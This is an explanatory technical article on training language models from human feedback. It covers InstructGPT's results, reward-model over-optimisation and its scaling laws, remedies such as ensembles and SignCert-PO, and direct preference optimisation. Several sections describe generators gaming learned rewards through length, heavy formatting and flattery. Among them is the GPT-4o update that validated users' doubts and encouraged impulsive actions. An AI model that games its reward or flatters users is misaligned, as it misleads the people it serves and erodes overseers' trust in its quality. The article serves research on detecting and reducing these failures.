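*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* tested the method on whatever customers asked for, rather than only on summarising, which has fairly clear standards. Most prompts came from people trying out earlier models in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface. Labellers classed 46% of the prompts as requests for open-ended writing and 11% as brainstorming. Most of the rest were questions, chat, rewriting and summaries.

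OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked model outputs to train the reward model. The researchers then ran PPO on 31,000 customer prompts and tested the resulting models on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples to help it follow instructions.

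GPT-3 was at some disadvantage because many test prompts came from people already using instruction-following models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the results were similar. The extra training for the largest model, including both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

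### How much of the gain came from the reward

The comparison with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of two kinds of training, because InstructGPT learned from example answers before reinforcement learning began. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from examples is a fairer test of the reward. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs in 73% of those comparisons.

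The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough way to divide the gain over GPT-3 between supervised fine-tuning and reward training. An 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73, and a 73.4% win rate over the supervised model corresponds to ln(0.734/0.266) ≈ 1.01. By this estimate, reward training accounts for a little under 60% of the gain.

The division is imprecise. The same calculation with the 71% win rate over GPT-3 with examples in its prompt gives a total of only 0.90, which would make the contribution of supervised fine-tuning negative. But labellers preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 with examples. The margins of error, two to four percentage points, are wide enough to explain the contradiction.

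The kind of training example also matters. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons with the supervised model trained on the labellers' answers, and the T0 model won only 27%. Both collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification, which were a small part of what customers wanted.

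Neither the summarisation study nor InstructGPT shows whether reward training is the best use of a labeller's time. The reward-trained models benefited from all the human work that went into the supervised ones, plus tens of thousands of rankings, so some of the gain may come from the extra human input rather than the method. A fair comparison would spend the same money on more and better example answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* acknowledges that its researchers couldn't afford this test, having already paid for thousands of hours of labelling. They still expected reward learning to have an advantage on tasks where writing a good answer takes much more skill or time than recognising one.

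### Losses on other tests

Reward training made InstructGPT worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. OpenAI called this an alignment tax, because the model's better behaviour came with lower ability on other tasks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP are reading comprehension tests, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a description.

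| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Most of the loss on SQuAD and translation came from reinforcement learning, but the DROP score had already collapsed after supervised fine-tuning. The scores may overstate how much ability the models lost, because the reading tests measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so a wordier reply scores lower even when it is correct.

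The last column shows the remedy that OpenAI adopted, which was to mix ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{z}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data and γ sets how much that text counts. The first term is the usual reward with its KL penalty, and the second is next-token training. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining texts for every sampled output. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the mix, and it is these models that OpenAI named InstructGPT.

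The remedy reversed most of the decline in scores on SQuAD and translation, more than all of it on HellaSwag, and very little of it on DROP. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score also came close to GPT-3's, at 33.3 compared with 35.3.

Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell considerably, and scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures drift on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't require.

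### What a preference is evidence of

The judges in these experiments closely resembled the people who had supplied the training data, and in many cases were the same people. To check whether InstructGPT had merely learned its labellers' tastes, OpenAI also asked labellers who had supplied no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had. This rules out overfitting to the tastes of those particular labellers, but the new labellers came from the same two companies, Upwork and Scale AI, and did the same paid job, so their preferences are weak evidence of what anyone else would prefer.

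The labellers also hadn't written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted and couldn't see how the answer would be used. A high win rate therefore means that an answer looked helpful to a careful outsider. OpenAI didn't measure whether it solved the customer's problem.

On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained on example answers as well as the reward, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the reward.

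TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. By automatic scoring, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of them, the supervised model to 27% and InstructGPT to 69%, so nearly all of the improvement came from reward training. In human evaluations, however, the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though labellers preferred its outputs to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

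InstructGPT's mistakes show how an answer can appeal to a judge and still be wrong. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and listed several. The researchers suspected that it tended to hedge because their instructions had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model may have learned to give higher scores to answers that merely sounded cautious.

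The labelling instructions also affected how the model handled harmful requests. During training, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluations. When asked to be respectful, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.20 against 0.23. When asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, it scored 0.40 against GPT-3's 0.29. The supervised model scored 0.26 on the same request, so the extra toxicity came from reinforcement learning, which had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

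### Where learned rewards are used now

InstructGPT's training used only one reward, the learned preference reward. Language-model developers who described their training in 2025 and 2026 often combined such a reward with others, and some did not use one.

The case for leaving out the reward model is strongest when a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning had a clear test of correctness that a program could run. The model's developers therefore saw no reason to train a reward model, whose noise might have obscured the useful part of the gradient.

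DeepSeek made a similar choice for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which draws on DeepSeek's own report, the company used GRPO with fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. It avoided neural reward models because it had found that the generator might exploit them during large-scale training. R1-Zero was an experiment in reasoning, so this choice is little evidence of how DeepSeek trains its models for ordinary conversation.

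A model can also learn from preferences without a separate reward model, as Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models did during their direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, argues that preference tuning is good for shaping a model's taste but poor for improving its correctness, and that developers working on reasoning or tool-using agents often skip it.

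Developers of general assistants still have to decide how to train a model for requests with no checkable answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution in unusual detail. The team, then at Amazon, started from a public base model with 106 billion parameters and trained it in eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning came first, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions, general tool use, coding agents and web search, in that order. The last stage used RLHF to improve open-ended answers that no strict test could score.

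The order mostly reflects how easily the generator could exploit each reward. Mathematics and code came early because their checks are hard to exploit. An AI judge scored instruction following against written criteria, but this reward also came early because the generator already met most of the criteria and had little room to exploit the judge. Chang and colleagues considered the preference reward the easiest to exploit, so they put it last to limit how long the generator trained against it.

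The researchers measured the effect of the last training stage, RLHF, on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. RLHF raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the three search benchmarks, which the researchers had measured just before this stage, stayed the same or fell slightly, with the largest drop from 54.0 to 51.4. The side effects were therefore small on the abilities they could compare directly.

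Even after RLHF, the model trailed in creative writing. The base model's original developer had released its own trained version, which won 60.3% of the time. Chang and colleagues don't report a creative-writing score from before the search stage, so it is unclear whether the six earlier rounds of reinforcement learning had damaged the model's writing or never improved it.

People also now use the term RLHF more loosely. Chang and colleagues collected no new human judgements for any stage and relied on public data. Unlike the results of the OpenAI experiments, their gain on Arena-Hard isn't direct evidence that people prefer the new answers, because an AI judge measured it.

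Like the Amazon recipe, leading models combine RLHF with verifiable rewards, according to Lambert. How much each contributes is harder to establish. Chang and colleagues complain that most developers give little detail about this part of training and are least likely to disclose the details another team would need. To estimate how much preferences shaped a closed commercial model, an outsider would need to know how many comparisons its developer collected, who or what made them, and how long the generator trained against each reward.

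## What goes wrong when the reward is pursued too far?

A learned reward can keep rising after the outputs have started to get worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained several summarisers against an early version of its reward model, each with a different KL coefficient, so that some stayed close to the reference model and others drifted far from it. Labellers then compared the summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the summaries less as the scores rose.

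Researchers call it over-optimisation when training goes so far against the proxy reward (the learned score) that real quality stalls or falls. It also happens with overlap formulas such as ROUGE. When the same team picked the best of many summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they picked by a reward model. ROUGE matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from a model trained only on examples, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on pairs from the reward-trained model.

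### Why selecting for the score selects for its errors

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers of exactly equal quality, and the reward model scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will score about 2.5 above the average, all of it error. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the top answer will score about 3.5 above the average, and about half of that will be real. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

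$$\mathbb E[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of error can't explain the fall in quality. It makes high-scoring outputs worse than their scores suggest, but expected quality still rises with the score, so stronger selection never lowers it. For quality to fall, the errors must grow faster than quality does among the highest-scoring outputs.

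The toy example can be changed to include such an error. Suppose C is a long, neatly formatted answer that misses the question. The reward model still gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, but their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0. Best-of-n sampling then has these expected values:

| n | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 0.41 |
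| 16 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

At first, selection mostly replaces A with B, which is a real improvement. Once A is rare, selection mostly replaces B with C. The reward model wrongly prefers C to B throughout, but this matters little while C is uncommon.

C is also the output the judges saw least often, because the original generator seldom produced it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. It may score longer answers higher at any length, including lengths nobody has judged.

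### A simulated judge

Tracing the rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a model. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality, or gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

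With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. Two formulas fitted the average gold reward, with the original generator's average set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how much the generator gains from moving, and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. This β is not the KL coefficient, which was zero in nearly all of these runs.

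Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, but it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

### Where the curves peak

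The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Invented constants can illustrate the two curves. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples per answer. The whole gain disappears by a divergence of 16, but reaching that point takes about 24 million samples per answer, more than most developers would be willing to draw. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. Sampling doesn't limit reinforcement learning in the same way, because a training run can move from the peak to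 zero just by continuing.

Two methods can diverge equally but optimise by different amounts. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave a later and higher peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d ≈ 4.5 to d ≈ 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

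More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Giving both outputs even odds every time yields a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

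A KL penalty didn't move the peak in the gold reward, and affected that reward in much the same way as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

The simulated judge also hides part of the problem, because a gold reward model makes mistakes of its own and the curves leave out any gap between its preferences and what people want. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Using a proxy with 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge". Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34, which is over-optimisation as the study defines it. But best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge.

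### Length, formatting and flattery

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation of which errors a generator tends to find. A reward model must compress many criteria into one number, which preserves features that are easy to detect and often accompany good answers. Producing more of those features is easier than reasoning better, so training favours them. The survey also argues that the problem gets worse as generators become more capable, but Gao and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues expected that their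 curves might break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

Length is the best-documented of these features. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers made small edits that improved existing summaries. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the edit also made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

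Newer reward models can have a much stronger bias. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested an ordinary reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the hardest pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, it picked the better answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the easiest pairs it was right 76.4% of the time.

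Wang and colleagues, who study how generators respond to edited reward models, measured the effect of formatting on reward by deleting it from 18,537 responses without changing any other characters. Removing headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations, removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. Either kind alone therefore earned most of the reward that formatting added. After 600 training steps, the generators had learned to use both heavily, with an average of about 16 headers or bold phrases and about as many list markers per response.

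Flattery is harder to detect by rule, because whether agreement is flattery depends on whether the user was right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

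OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The case differs from Gao and colleagues' experiments because OpenAI had changed the mixture of rewards, and its account gives no reason to think that a shorter run on the same mixture would have been safe. A better reward model wouldn't fix the problem, because even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up clicks would reward flattery if users click the button when flattered.

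### Forecasting what an edited reward model will do

Developers who find a bias usually edit the reward model, for example by retraining it on cleaner data or adding a penalty for length. They then learn whether the edit worked only after an expensive training run. Wang and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no training. They sample about 16 responses per prompt from the current generator and score each with both the old and the new reward model. For a feature $f$, such as length, they compute its covariance with the change in reward among responses to the same prompt:

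$$\text{change in } f\;\approx\;\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f,\;r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The constant κ depends on how fast and how long the generator trains. Policy gradient training makes high-scoring samples more likely, so a feature should spread if the edit raised scores specifically for samples that contain it.

Suppose that in the toy example only C contains a list, and an edit lowers C's reward from 2 to 0. The average change in reward is −0.2 and the average number of lists is 0.1, so their covariance is 0.1 × (−2) − 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.18, and lists should become rarer. If the true qualities are 0, 1 and 0, the covariance between quality and the change in reward is 0 − 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.06, so quality should rise.

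Wang and colleagues trained eight edited reward models that gave more or less reward to headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of outside resources. A ninth model kept the original rewards as a placebo. They then took six partly trained generators, each with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each one against each of the nine reward models for 200 more steps, for a total of 54 runs. They settled all their forecasts before the first run. Two of the edits made so many responses reach the length limit that the researchers excluded both edits, under a rule they had also set in advance.

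For the remaining six edits, the covariance explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length. The covariance forecasts for the six generators agreed on the direction of 20 of the 24 changes, and all 20 were correct. A simpler forecast, based only on how much the edit changed the reward for each kind of formatting, explained 50%. It failed mainly on length, where it explained 7% of the change, compared with 84% for the covariance. Developers replace a reward model more often than they adjust how much it rewards headers, so the researchers also tested three real upgrades. For these, the covariance explained 66% of the change, using values of κ from the first experiment.

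Quality was harder to forecast. The researchers measured it with a gold reward, the average score of two stronger reward models. Between steps 20 and 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost correctly, with a rank correlation with the observed changes of 0.89 for gold reward and 0.94 for the gap between proxy and gold. By steps 160 to 200, the ranking by that gap had reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the ranking observed at step 25 had also reversed by step 200. The three real upgrades, however, kept their order.

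The edits that cut the reward for headers moved the generators furthest from their starting point, and the gap later grew most where the generators had moved furthest. None of the real upgrades made such a cut, which may be why their ranking held. The researchers found this pattern only after seeing the results. In a later test with a matched cut and rise, the generator again moved further after the cut, but gold reward did not fall with the distance. A covariance computed from samples at one point in training describes the incentives at that point. By step 200 the generator was producing different responses, and after the cuts the incentives had changed with them.

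The KL coefficient did not affect how quickly formatting increased at first, but raising it from 0.0025 to 0.01 cut the eventual increase by about half. A developer who raises the coefficient should therefore expect the generator to start exploiting a new error just as quickly.

### Ensembles and cautious scores

An experiment can show that a remedy prevents the fall in quality only within the range tested. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Where the five disagree, at least one must be wrong. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

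Suppose all five models give B a score of 1, while four give C a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2. C's average is 2, so averaging still ranks C above B. But C's lowest score is −2, and subtracting half its variance of 4 from its average gives 0. B scores 1 on both of these measures, so both cautious methods rank B higher.

Coste and colleagues used a simulated gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had, but in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, the cautious methods showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but averaging over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

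With PPO, the cautious methods only reduced the fall. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it over the 3,000 training steps without noticeably reducing quality. A KL penalty alone could also prevent the fall, but with noisy labels it needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was considerably lower. The ensemble therefore made a weaker penalty sufficient, which let the generator move further from its starting point.

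An ensemble of reward models can't detect an error that all its members share. If the human judges favoured longer outputs, models trained on the same comparisons will all learn to do so too, and their agreement will make the biased scores look reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and others that found generators exploiting such errors.

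Ono and colleagues' own remedy, SignCert-PO, works with a single reward model. An advantage with the wrong sign makes a bad sample more likely, so they ask how easily each sign could be wrong. If $h$ is the reward model's hidden state, the smallest change in the weights of its last layer that would flip the sign of sample $j$'s advantage $A_j$ is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

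where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state of the group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. Samples with a robust sign keep nearly their full weight, and samples with a fragile one count for little or even push the generator the other way.

The researchers compared this with ordinary Dr. GRPO training and three other remedies: an ensemble with the variance penalty; BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained; and AdvPO, which optimises against a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a stronger model, acting as the gold judge, preferred to a reference answer.

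| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, no remedy | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

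Ordinary training left the Qwen model worse at following instructions than it was before, so over-optimisation can more than erase the gains from training. Training with the ensemble also left the Pythia summariser worse than it was before. The ensemble's three members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size equal, but larger members didn't help in that case. These results are hard to reconcile with Coste and colleagues' success, and they suggest that an ensemble's benefit depends a good deal on the models and the task.

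SignCert-PO delays the drop in gold reward. On the Pythia summaries it ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary training reached at its best point, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. But when the researchers lowered the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with SignCert-PO too. They also used the gold judge to choose every method's settings. A developer who trains on human preferences has no inexpensive judge of this kind, so all the remedies in the table may do worse in practice.

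Duan and colleagues change the reward model by building the reward from many non-negative factors that training pushes towards zero. Each answer's score depends on a few features, and features that predict preferences unreliably lose their weight. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12. Although the change removed most of the length bias, accuracy on the whole benchmark rose only from 57.3% to 60.4%. Two experts preferred answers from a Llama model trained against the new reward to the original Llama's in 51% of comparisons and judged them worse in 31%. The experts didn't compare these answers with those of a Llama trained against an ordinary reward model, so it is unclear how much the change to the reward contributed.

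### Fresh comparisons

Another approach is to keep the reward model up to date as the generator changes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, do this without new human labels. At each step they feed the generator's own hidden states into the reward model and retrain its last layers on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring samples. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 5.2 to 8.0 points higher than with ordinary RLOO training, and 2.9 to 6.1 points higher after controlling for length. But the labels for those pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if it wrongly scores a worse sample above a better one, the new pairs will repeat the mistake.

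New human comparisons can correct it, because judges see the outputs that the generator has recently learned to produce. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac dk\Big)=d\big(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k\big)$$

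The rounds therefore add $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold reward. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten rounds, each stopped at its peak, would bring ten times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds but didn't test it. Fresh comparisons also don't change the random part of the error, which α reflects.

Wang and colleagues note that over-optimisation persists when developers repeat the rounds of training, citing experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). Those experiments also used a simulated judge. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, but so did the gains. Restarting each round from the original model was safest, though it limited how much the generator could improve. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had over-optimised early.

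## Can ranked samples train the generator without a separate reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on comparisons without a separate reward model, using almost the same loss that developers use to fit one. It is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. But in most recent tests, a generator improves more when it keeps getting feedback on its new samples, and a reward model is a convenient source of that feedback.

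### Turning the optimum into a loss

The formula for the penalised optimum gives the best generator for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round, so that it gives the reward for which a particular generator is best. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*=\frac1Z\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

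Nobody can compute Z, but it depends only on the prompt. The term $\beta\ln Z(x)$ therefore cancels in the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, and replacing the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the trainable generator $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

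$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training requires only the generator, the frozen reference model and a stored set of comparisons. For each comparison, the program computes the probability each model gives to the two outputs. The loss can be differentiated directly because computing it involves no random sampling.

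Write $\hat\Delta$ for the quantity inside the brackets. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\big(1-\sigma(\hat\Delta)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each training step makes the winner more likely relative to the loser and gives more weight to comparisons the generator currently gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

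Suppose the toy generator trains with β = 1 on a single comparison, in which C beats A. At the start, the generator equals the reference model, so $\hat\Delta$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. A step of size 1 raises C's logit by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5, which changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. B also becomes more likely, although it was not part of the comparison.

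### The reward model inside the generator

After training, each output has an implicit reward, $\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the toy optimum at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus ln Z ≈ 0.77, so they predict the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function has exactly one equivalent of this form, where two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt.

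The proof requires the reference model to give every output some probability. For DPO to produce the same generator as RLHF, the generator must also be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and both methods must optimize their objectives exactly. The comparisons must also cover enough outputs. Otherwise, many different rewards fit the comparisons equally well, and the two methods may learn different ones.

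Coverage is the hardest of these conditions to meet. If judges compared only A and B, a generator that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.01, 0.99 and 0 has the same DPO loss as one that produces them with probabilities 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9, because B is 99 times as likely as A in both. The loss therefore does not stop the generator from producing C.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that DPO has solutions that PPO cannot reach. The example's reference model never produces the third output, which breaks DPO's assumption. If that output had even a tiny starting probability, a reward model could fit the comparisons and still overrate it enough to lead PPO to the same solution. In the paper's more informative experiment, with eight prompts and eight possible responses, both DPO and the reward model overrated some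 responses that the comparisons didn't cover, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses unlikely because it sampled them during training and the KL penalty applied to them.

### Longer rankings

DPO also works with whole rankings. In the Plackett–Luce formula, $e^{r}$ becomes $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$ times a factor that depends only on the prompt, and this factor cancels between the top and bottom of each fraction. With $w_k=\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)$, the probability of the ranking is

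$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{w_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}w_j^{\,\beta}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Before training, every ratio is 1, so each of the six rankings of the toy outputs has a probability of 1/6. At the optimum for β = 1, the ranking C, B, A has a probability of 0.49, the same as under the original reward model.

### Other losses for ranked samples

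Several methods keep DPO's $\hat\Delta$ but change the function applied to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) writes all of them as $g(\hat\Delta)$, with $g(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ for DPO.

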